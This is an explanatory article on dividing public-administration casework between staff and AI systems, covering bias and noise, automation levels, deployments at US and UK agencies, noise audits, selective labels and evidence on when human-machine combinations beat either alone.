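# Combining human and machine decision-making in public administration without passing human errors to AI

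## How public bodies decide, and what AI does in their decisions

Much of public administration is deciding individual cases. Benefit agencies, tax offices, child protection services, asylum authorities and employment services apply general law to particular people. A caseworker is an official who decides such cases or prepares the decisions. Agencies have used software for decades to keep files and calculate payments. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to score cases for risk, sort them into queues, summarise documents, recommend outcomes and decide some simple cases. The public body that uses such a system is its deployer, whoever built it. A deployer must decide which parts of a case to give to staff and which to software, and how to stop the software from repeating past mistakes by staff.

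### One claim from application to appeal

In an invented case, Rosa Lind, a 52-year-old canteen cook with a damaged spine, applies online for a disability benefit. She files the form eleven days late because she was in hospital.

A program compares Lind's age and contribution record with the agency's databases, which takes no judgment unless the records conflict. She also asks for an advance on her first payment. A model could score that request for fraud risk and send it to an official if the score is high. A week later she writes in her online account that she cannot go on like this. A caseworker who reads the message will probably see that it is urgent, but may not reach it in time among thousands of others. Software could sort the queue. *DWP: Urgent Journal Messages*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that does this for Universal Credit, the main British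 benefit for people on low incomes. The model predicts from the words of a message whether the sender may be at risk of harm. The headline of PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) puts the volume at two million messages a month.

Lind's medical evidence runs to 240 pages from three hospitals, which an AI system could summarise. The caseworker then decides the claim by judging how far the pain limits her working day, whether her own doctor's letter outweighs the report of an examiner who saw her for half an hour, and whether the hospital stay excuses the late form. The law may provide only that the agency can accept a late claim for "good reason". This wording gives the caseworker discretion, which is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a case. An AI system could still recommend an answer by comparing Lind's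 file with earlier ones. Once the caseworker has settled the facts, a program calculates the amount.

The agency refuses the claim and Lind appeals. A different official hears her in person, asks what a typical morning is like, and writes a reasoned decision. Officials may also use software at this stage. The Social Security Administration (2024), the US agency for pensions and disability benefits, listed a program called Insight in its inventory of AI uses. Insight analyses the text of disability decisions and alerts hearings and appeals officials to possible quality problems before the case moves on.

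Only one or two of these steps look like "the decision", but the others shape it. If the summary leaves out page 171, on nerve damage, the caseworker decides a weaker claim than the one Lind made.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

Official labels are a poor guide to what a system does. In *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and says it has used such technology for more than 20 years. Asking how a system gets from the case file to its output is more useful.

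Fixed-rule software applies a rule that people have written. For example, it might approve applicants who have reached the required age and have enough years of contributions, and send all other files to an official. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can check it. The software goes wrong when the rule is wrong or when its writers did not foresee a case.

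Developers train a predictive model on past cases instead of writing out its rule. For each case, they supply a set of facts and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs are close to the labels. For a new case with facts *x*, the model returns an estimated probability *p(x)*. The deployer picks a threshold *t*; cases with *p(x)* above *t* go to an investigator, and the rest go through. If the label is "an official found fraud", *p(x)* estimates the probability that an official would find fraud in a case like this one. That equals the probability of fraud only if the officials were right and the cases they examined resemble the ones they did not.

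A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write. Agencies use language models on case files, where they can process an interview transcript and produce a summary, a draft letter or a recommendation with reasons. A model built on form fields cannot process a transcript, but its output is easier to check. A language model can produce different summaries of the same transcript, and a fluent summary can still omit or misstate a fact.

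*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) separates such systems more sharply using four criteria: whether a user can trace how the system gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system learns from experience, and whether it can draw on data beyond its original input. Together, these place a system on a five-step scale of technical autonomy. A simple calculator is at the bottom. The next step covers systems whose output is still deterministic but whose weighting of factors nobody can fully follow, such as a predictive model that an agency freezes between retrainings. Systems that keep learning in use rank higher. The scale has no step for a language model with a search tool, which can draw on new documents but doesn't learn from its cases.

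### Bias, noise and discretion

A cognitive bias is an error in judgment that leans predictably in one direction. Suppose Lind can actually work ten hours a week, and four caseworkers estimate the figure after reading a form with "20 hours" at the top. They answer 12, 14, 16 and 18, an average of 15, which is five hours too high. All four estimated too high because they were influenced by the first number they saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

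Noise is variation between judgments that should be the same. The four caseworkers read the same file, but their judgments differ by up to six hours, so Lind's benefit depends on which caseworker happens to open the file.

The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Write *J* for a judgment and *c* for the correct answer:

mean of (*J* − *c*)² = (mean of *J* − *c*)² + variance of *J*

In the example this gives 30 = 25 + 5, where 25 comes from bias and 5 from noise. A model that learned to reproduce the caseworkers' average would answer 15 every time, removing the noise but keeping the bias. In a real agency nobody knows *c*, which makes bias harder to spot than noise. Noise shows up when caseworkers disagree, but a bias they share does not make them disagree.

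Some variation is legitimate, though. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because their daily choices determine what the law means in practice for the people they deal with. They need discretion because people's situations are too varied for a rulebook. But they also have too many clients and too little time, and Lipsky described how they cope by falling back on routines and stereotypes. A caseworker can therefore use the same discretion to accept Lind's late form or to refuse it to clear the queue.

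Automation tends to move this freedom to other people rather than abolish it. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, writing in 2002 about Dutch student grants and traffic fines, observed that once software handles the cases, its designers hold much of the discretion that frontline staff used to have.

### The usual lists of strengths

Writers on the subject commonly credit machines with consistency, scale and memory, and people with understanding context, noticing unusual facts, dealing directly with the claimant and being accountable for the result. Such lists go back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts drew one up for air traffic control. A recent example, *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024), describes people as vulnerable to cognitive biases and machines as weak in new situations with incomplete information.

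It is best to treat every item as a hypothesis. Software with fixed rules treats identical files alike, but a language model may not. Applying a rule at scale helps if the rule is right, but a wrong rule affects everyone. A database that keeps thirty years of Lind's contributions also keeps the typing error somebody made in 1998.

The list of human strengths needs the same caution. A caseworker may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the machine lacks, such as how Lind moved when she got up from her chair. This information improves the decision only if the caseworker interprets it correctly. Personal contact can reveal facts that the forms don't cover, but it can also favour claimants who present themselves well. An official can give a court reasons for a decision, but may have composed them after making it.

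### Five levels of automation

Simmler and Frischknecht also grade systems by how much they do before a person steps in, which is separate from how the systems work. They use five levels, four of them taken from a 1987 scale. Van Rooy adopts these levels and proposes that each encourages its own human biases. The table applies the levels to Lind's claim.

| Level | What happens to the claim | Biases that Van Rooy expects |
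|---|---|---|
| 1. Offers decisions | The system lists options; the caseworker chooses | Anchoring, confirmation bias, availability |
| 2. Executes with human approval | The system proposes one outcome and issues it once the caseworker agrees | Overconfidence, automation bias |
| 3. Executes if no human vetoes | The system issues its decision unless the caseworker stops it | Status quo bias, omission bias |
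| 4. Executes and then informs | The system issues the decision and notifies the caseworker | Hindsight bias, automation bias |
| 5. Executes fully automated | The system issues the decision and notifies no official | Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity |

At Level 1 the caseworker still makes the choice, and may wrongly favour the option at the top of the list, the one that fits an existing belief (confirmation bias) or the one that resembles an easily remembered case (availability). At Level 2 a caseworker may reject good advice out of overconfidence, or follow machine advice despite signs that it is wrong (automation bias). At Level 3 doing nothing lets the decision take effect, and people often prefer to leave things as they are or to avoid blame for an active step. At higher levels, staff may convince themselves afterwards that they saw the result coming, or lose the working knowledge they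 need to step in.

Van Rooy's remedies follow the same levels. They include a wider spread of options at Level 1, training on the system's limits at Level 2, and a duty to actively confirm critical decisions at Level 3, so that people choose consciously when they don't veto. They also include reviews after the event at Level 4 and simulation exercises at Level 5. Most of these remedies aim to move people from quick, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction Van Rooy takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

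Van Rooy's proposal is conceptual, with no new data. Its examples are imagined policies on matters such as traffic lights and interest rates, not decisions about individuals. The paper is also inconsistent about where biases occur, placing anchoring first at Level 1 and later at Level 2, and overconfidence first at Level 2 and later at Level 3. The broad idea that rising automation replaces errors of choice with errors of inattention is plausible, but only experiments with caseworkers can confirm it.

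One of Van Rooy's real examples of Level 5 is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against benefit recipients without proper oversight. Its software needed no machine learning. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and treated the difference from the reported amounts as overpaid benefit. A very simple system can still act with almost no human check, which is a good reason to keep the two scales separate.

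The levels begin with systems that offer a decision, so they leave out tools that only sort or summarise, even though these tools determine what the caseworker reads.

### Three systems in use in 2026

Agencies now run all three kinds of system on a large scale. Since December 2025 the US Social Security Administration has let software decide standard online applications for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, without any action by staff. The agency's *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA) for Standard Medicare-Only Internet Claims (iClaims)* (2026), an instruction to its offices revised in January 2026, sets fixed, narrow criteria. Applicants must, among other things, be US citizens by birth, apply within a seven-month window, have 40 quarters of contributions, prefer English and have no earlier claim on file. All other applications go to a technician. This is deferral,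 in which the machine decides some cases and hands the rest to a person, and for the standard claims it comes close to Level 5. By late June 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims from end to end and was extending the method to certain retirement claims. The narrow criteria keep hard cases away from the software, but they also make naturalised citizens and people who prefer Spanish wait for a technician, however simple their claims.

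Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a predictive model to detect possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. *DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, but withholds how many the model scored. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who sees no score and is not told that a model chose the case. A random control group of requests goes into the same queue, and the Department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The Department writes that a human makes every payment decision, but it also compares waiting times for referred requests with those for requests "approved automatically", so officials appear to decide only the referred requests. The model was still running in April 2026, according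 to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026).

The UK Home Office uses language models in asylum cases, with one tool to summarise interview transcripts and another to search country policy. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that pilot staff using the summary tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts, and that sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without it. But specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show what caseworkers would have done with those. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes the way the Home Office uses the tools, reports in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the summary tool was fully rolled out in April 2026. In October, the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported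 that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The minister responsible told Parliament that AI does not decide asylum applications (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026), but a caseworker could still base a decision on a faulty summary.

A deployer handling Rosa Lind's claim has to solve three problems at once. It has to keep the strengths of both staff and software, within any legal limits on decisions by machine alone. It has to use its old records without passing on the anchoring, prejudice and shortcuts that went into them. And it has to treat Lind humanely, which some critics say a system without empathy cannot do. The solutions can conflict. For example, letting caseworkers accept a late form from someone in hospital makes room for compassion but also reintroduces noise.

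## Comparing staff and machine on the same cases

To find out whether software would improve its decisions, an agency first has to measure the decisions it makes now. Its records probably show how many claims it grants and how long each one takes, but they don't show whether two caseworkers would give Rosa Lind the same answer.

### The noise audit

In a noise audit, several caseworkers judge the same files independently and the agency compares their answers. The idea comes from insurance. In an interview excerpted by Thingfinder (2018), Daniel Kahneman described an insurance company that wrote up routine cases for an experiment on its own staff. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that when two underwriters priced the same case, the two prices typically differed by 55% of their average. Executives had expected about 10%.

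Suppose a benefit agency gives five caseworkers one file for which a panel of experts has already settled the correct payment, £600 a month. The caseworkers answer £520, £560, £580, £600 and £640. Their mean is £580, so the bias is −£20, and the noise, measured as a standard deviation, is £40. The average squared error, or mean squared error, is again the sum of the two squares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

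2,000 = 400 + 1,600

Removing the bias would cut the error to 1,600, while halving the noise would cut it to 800. Kahneman makes the general point in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) that reducing either kind of error improves accuracy, but the two need different remedies. However, the formula treats an £80 underpayment and an £80 overpayment as equally bad, and an agency may not.

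Averaging independent judgments is the simplest way to reduce noise. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that the average of twelve has 1/√12, or about 0.29, of the noise of a single judgment, while any bias they share stays the same. In the example, averaging the judgments of twelve caseworkers would reduce the error to about 533, of which 400 is bias. No agency can put twelve people on every claim, but a fixed formula removes the noise more cheaply.

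An audit with many files can also show what kind of noise an office has. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies Kahneman's ideas to radiotherapy, splits it as follows:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between generous and strict officials. Pattern noise arises when officials differ over particular kinds of case. Suppose one of two caseworkers sets a figure £30 above their joint average on a back-pain file and £50 above it on a depression file, and the other is equally far below on each. The level noise is £40, each caseworker's average distance from the joint figure. The pattern noise is £10, because that distance is £10 smaller on back pain and £10 larger on depression. The squared noise is 1,700, of which level contributes 1,600 and pattern 100. Worked examples of what each amount means might reduce the level noise, but reducing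 the pattern noise requires a closer look at how the two read depression files. Kahneman also told McKinsey Quarterly that one person can give different answers to the same problem on two occasions. An agency can check this by sending a caseworker the same file again some weeks later, with the names changed.

*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) points out that test files may not resemble the cases staff meet, and that officials may know how to answer a test but behave differently at work. It helps to use real closed files and to slip some into the ordinary queue. The panel should also mark the files on which the law allows more than one answer, since variation there may be legitimate discretion.

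### Asylum decisions

Much of the public evidence on inconsistency comes from comparing officials' approval rates, especially in US asylum cases. Asylum officers, who are caseworkers in regional offices, and immigration judges both decide these cases. The judges sit in courts, but these courts belong to the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68% depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of being granted asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

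The gaps between judges have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from the nonpartisan US data project TRAC, reports that over six years judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in the San Francisco court and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Such gaps within a court matter more than gaps between courts, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains. If a court assigns cases at random, judges with enough cases receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, whereas courts in different cities do not. *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*, from the advocacy group Human Rights First, compares asylum offices, so the same caution applies. The Houston office granted none of the 14 Nicaraguan applications it decided in fiscal year 2020, against a national average of 44%, but the sample is small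 and the applicants may have differed.

*Asylum* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, used statistics to estimate how much the same representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum would vary between judges. The estimate was 47 percentage points if the claim began with an asylum officer and 57 points if it began in court. The auditors could not control for the merits of each claim, because the courts had designed their case system to track workload.

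Auerbach and Sobel argue that this literature exaggerates the problem. Part of their argument is hard to dispute. A gap in grant rates is not the same as disagreement about cases, since two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree on every case or on none. The grant rates of the most extreme judges also reveal little about typical judges. Auerbach and Sobel took applications from 2007 to 2014 that had begun with an asylum officer. They compared the judge who first received each case with another judge sitting in the same court that day who could have received it. They estimate that the two would agree in 78.2% of cases.

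No two judges decided the same case, so the 78.2% agreement estimate depends on an assumption about how far unrecorded evidence would sway both judges the same way. Without that assumption, agreement could be anywhere between 62.7% and 88.4%. Even at 78.2%, more than one applicant in five would have had a different result with another judge. The estimate also includes many cases in which a judge may never have ruled on the merits. Only about 40% of the applications ended in a grant or a denial. Applicants withdrew or abandoned many of the others, all of which count as "not granted".

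Judges who refuse nearly everyone will also agree on most cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted 5.5% of claims in June 2026, after the government had replaced many of the judges. Two judges who each granted 5.5% of claims at random would agree about 90% of the time (0.055² + 0.945²). A government can therefore make decisions more uniform without improving them. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky had warned against drastic responses to *Refugee Roulette* and argued that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency.

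A noise audit avoids most of this dispute, because the agency sees what two officials do with the same file.

### The "hungry judge"

A well-known study of judges' meal breaks gives much weaker support for software, and an agency should not rely on it. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 decisions by eight Israeli judges on early release from prison. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never just before a break, and the rate returned to its earlier level after the break.

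*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) shows how often writers on AI in law use Danziger and colleagues' result to argue for automated aids, and sets out the objections. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held once they allowed for legal representation, but they did not report whether the effect shrank.

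Judges' planning could produce the same pattern. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires but won't start a case that looks too long for the time left. Favourable rulings take longer, so they become rarer towards the end of each simulated session. Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect.

Fatigue may still matter in quick decisions. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, studied traffic courts in one Arkansas county, where court staff and lawyers said the order of cases was random. At first hearings, which took about a minute, the share of charges that judges dismissed fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at its end. Trials, which took an hour or two, showed no such pattern. A caseworker clearing a queue of short claims may be more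 like the judge at a first hearing. An agency can check whether its staff's decisions change in the same way if its system records when they open and close each file.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Noise is one reason to expect a formula to do better than people, and psychologists have tested this expectation for more than seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. He found about twenty studies that compared the two on outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one of the studies, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and seeing their test results,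 but a formula with only two numbers did at least as well.

Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, reached similar findings. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than people on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. People did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which suggests that personal contact is not a human advantage in every task. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) found formulas 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies of mental health practitioners.

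The gap was wider in hiring, which is closer to the work of an employment service. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) found that combining applicants' data by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas giving every factor equal weight often beat expert judgment, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from consistency. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports mixed evidence that machine learning beats older statistical methods in criminal justice, perhaps because the tools use only a few simple facts about each person. An agency should therefore try a checklist before it pays for a complex model.

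All these studies are about predicting whether something will happen. They can't settle whether Lind had a "good reason" for sending her form late, because that depends on what the law means, and no later event will show who was right.

### Broken legs

Meehl also described a situation in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury is decisive but too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. In Lind's case, a model might predict from her age, trade and work record that she will be back at work within a year. A caseworker who has just read a surgeon's letter about a second operation on her spine has private information of this kind.

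People often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, when they haven't. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right. Ten of its errors involve a real broken leg, and caseworkers spot and reverse all ten. They also reverse 90 other predictions because of facts that only seem decisive, and the formula was right in 72 of those. The reversals correct 28 errors and create 72, so correct predictions fall from 800 to 756. If both kinds of error are equally serious, reversing predictions helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. Whether staff and machine together can do better than either alone depends partly on how well staff tell real broken legs from apparent ones.

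### Missing outcomes and other aims

An agency has to compare its staff and the model on the same set of its own cases. Accuracy is a poor measure because, if 2% of requests for advances are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. A better test holds the number of referrals constant. If staff send 50 of 1,000 requests to investigators, the model should also pick 50 from the same 1,000, and the agency can then count the frauds in each group.

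But the agency doesn't know what investigators would have found in the requests they never examined. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this problem arises well beyond criminal justice, particularly where officials screen people in or out.

Suppose an agency pays advances to 800 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 200. Of the 800, 80 never repay. If the agency had paid everyone, somewhere between 80 and 280 people would have failed to repay, and its records alone can't narrow that range. A developer might assume that the refused applicants would have behaved like paid applicants with the same recorded facts *x*:

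P(no repayment | *x*, refused) = P(no repayment | *x*, paid)

This assumption holds if caseworkers refused people on the recorded facts alone. If they also heard something on the telephone that rightly worried them, the refused applicants were riskier than their files suggest, and a model that would have paid them looks safer than it is. If what they heard was irrelevant, the assumption may do no harm, but nobody can tell from the files which is true. There are methods for filling such gaps, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that all of them depend on assumptions that can't be verified.

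The best remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes, as the random control group in the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud checks does. Random selection is less feasible for other decisions. An agency can't randomly choose children to leave in homes that its staff consider dangerous. It can send a random sample of its refusals for a second full review, although this produces another judgment rather than an outcome.

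Staff may also have aims that the model doesn't predict, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the omitted payoff problem. A caseworker who pays an advance to a father with no food in the house may know that he will struggle to repay it. A test that counts only repayments would record this as a mistake, even though the caseworker was pursuing another purpose of the benefit. The agency has to state those purposes, and how much each one counts, before it can say whether staff or the model decides better.

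### The bail study and its limits

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, addressed both problems in a study of New York City's criminal courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, mainly to predict who would fail to appear in court. They chose bail partly because the law limits judges to considering what defendants will do if released. That limit reduces the omitted payoff problem but doesn't remove it.

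The courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could compare the model with the judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. In simplified numbers, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, whose later conduct is on record, and count as jailed the ten whom the model rates as riskiest. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If 12 of the model's 80 miss court and 16 of the strict judges' 80 do, the model's selection was better.

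The study's best-known figures come from wider simulations. Following the model could have cut crime, which here mostly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These simulations also release some people whom judges had jailed, so they need assumptions about what those people would have done if released, and the researchers tested several.

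Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise the study's evidence on where judges went wrong. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor one. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Noise could explain this, since such a model removes the variation between judges.

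Later work narrows the conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a model only where such errors occurred gave better results, but whether replacing them everywhere was better depended on how one weighs jail against crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score that US courts use, and found that it misclassified more defendants and raised more false alarms than judges did.

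These percentages do not apply to a benefit agency, but an agency can use the same method if it assigns files at random among officials who approve claims at different rates.

### What to have on paper before building or buying

Several of these comparisons ran into trouble because nobody had kept the right records. The auditors of the US immigration courts had no data on the merits of claims, and Hemrajani and Hobert found that most US courts don't record how long each hearing takes. Before it builds or buys a system, an agency should have the following in writing:

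- The aims of the decision, including those that no model will predict, with the cost the agency attaches to each kind of error. Someone with the authority to set policy should sign this, because a developer will otherwise settle it by choosing a label and a threshold.
- The results of a noise audit, split into level and pattern noise, with some files judged twice by the same person.
- The panel's reference answers and how it reached them. If all its members come from the office under test, they may share its bias, so some should come from outside, such as appeal officials.
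- A list of the outcomes the agency sees and for which decisions, and its plan for the ones it doesn't see.
- For each case, the facts that bear on the merits, who first received the file and how, when staff opened and closed it, and any decisive fact from outside the file. Caseworkers should write that fact down when they decide, since hindsight will improve their reasons later.
- The performance of current staff and of a simple checklist on the same cases, at the same number of referrals. Errors should appear separately for groups the agency has a duty to treat equally.
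- The result that would lead the agency to keep its present method, which it should fix before anyone sees the supplier's figures.

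## When staff and machine together decide better than either alone

Once an agency knows how its staff and a machine each perform on the same cases, it can test what happens when staff see the machine's answer before deciding. Suppose caseworkers alone get 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, the machine alone gets 880, and caseworkers with the machine get 850. The agency has achieved augmentation, because staff do better with the machine than without it, but not synergy, which would take more than 880. An agency that compares only its staff before and after the system arrives would report 50 more correct decisions and miss that the machine alone would have added another 30.

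### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

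*g* ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gain of about five points. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is clear augmentation, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

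That result is now mainly of historical interest, since few of the experiments used language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers and found augmentation of *g* = 0.53. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. On those, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, at *g* = −0.35. The newer estimate shows that better AI has not produced synergy by itself, but it doesn't show that combinations have become worse, because the uncertainty ranges of the two synergy estimates overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026).

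AI agents did almost all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

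Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2026 analysis, sampling error could not explain about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% of the variation in synergy. An agency therefore can't use the average to predict its own result.

Some of the variation depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than either alone where people were stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, participants were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, participants were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at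 a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

The 2026 analysis also found better results, for both augmentation and synergy, where people and AI handled different parts of a task instead of both answering the same question. In Rosa Lind's claim, software might extract every mention of her spine from the 240 pages while the caseworker judges how far the pain limits her working day. The finding is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to settle the question. Agencies have good reason to try dividing the work, though it is too early to expect a gain.

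### From the laboratory to the agency

Experimental tasks involving hotel reviews and birds are very different from deciding disability claims. The experiments reflect what researchers chose to study, which may not resemble how organisations use AI. Many of the participants were crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments, and in the 2026 analysis they gained less from AI than other participants did. Trials with child-protection staff are closer to an agency's work.

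Some differences between the laboratory and the agency favour the agency. In a typical laboratory task, the participant sees only the picture or text that the machine sees, whereas a caseworker who has spoken to Lind knows things that the model doesn't. Caseworkers also do the same job for years and could learn where a system tends to fail.

Other features of the evidence make the average harder to apply to an agency. Every laboratory task has a right answer that the researchers know, while an agency may never learn whether a refusal was right. A participant with 30 photographs to sort has time to think about each, unlike a caseworker with a queue. The pooled figures also mix speed, accuracy and quality, and an agency that gains speed may not make more correct decisions. Because an agency can't predict its own results from the average, it needs to know what produces synergy.

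### Overrides and acceptances

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact answer for yes-or-no decisions. In their account a person and a machine each reach an answer, and a final decision follows. Suppose first that the final decision never departs from an answer the two share. Then only the disagreements matter, and each one can end in four ways:

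- a correct override, where staff keep their right answer against a wrong machine
- a wrong override, where staff keep their wrong answer against a right machine
- a correct acceptance, where staff give up a wrong answer for the machine's right one
- a wrong acceptance, where staff give up a right answer for the machine's wrong one

Synergy occurs if and only if correct overrides outnumber wrong overrides and correct acceptances outnumber wrong acceptances. In the opening example, staff and machine are both right in 720 of the 1,000 cases, only staff are right in 80, only the machine is right in 160, and neither is right in 40. After seeing the machine's answers, staff keep their own right answer in 50 of the 80 cases and accept the machine's in 110 of the 160.

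| Before staff see the advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 720 | 0 |
| Only staff right | 80 | 50 correct overrides | 30 wrong acceptances |
| Only the machine right | 160 | 110 correct acceptances | 50 wrong overrides |
| Neither right | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

The result depends on two subtractions:

final − staff alone = correct acceptances − wrong acceptances = 110 − 30 = 80

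final − machine alone = correct overrides − wrong overrides = 50 − 50 = 0

With the machine's help, staff get 80 more decisions right, but the agency does no better than if the machine had decided everything. If staff halve their wrong overrides from 50 to 25, the number of correct decisions rises to 905, more than staff or the machine would get right alone.

Telling staff to trust the machine more would not achieve this. If they override half as often but choose no better when to do so, correct and wrong overrides both fall to 25, and the total is still 880. Staff have to get better at recognizing when the machine is wrong. The invented caseworkers who reversed 100 predictions because of supposed "broken legs" did this badly, with 28 correct overrides and 72 wrong ones.

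When the machine alone decides better than staff alone, a combination that beats the machine also beats the staff, so only the cases where staff override the machine need checking. When staff alone decide better, the same reasoning applies to the cases where they accept the machine's recommendation.

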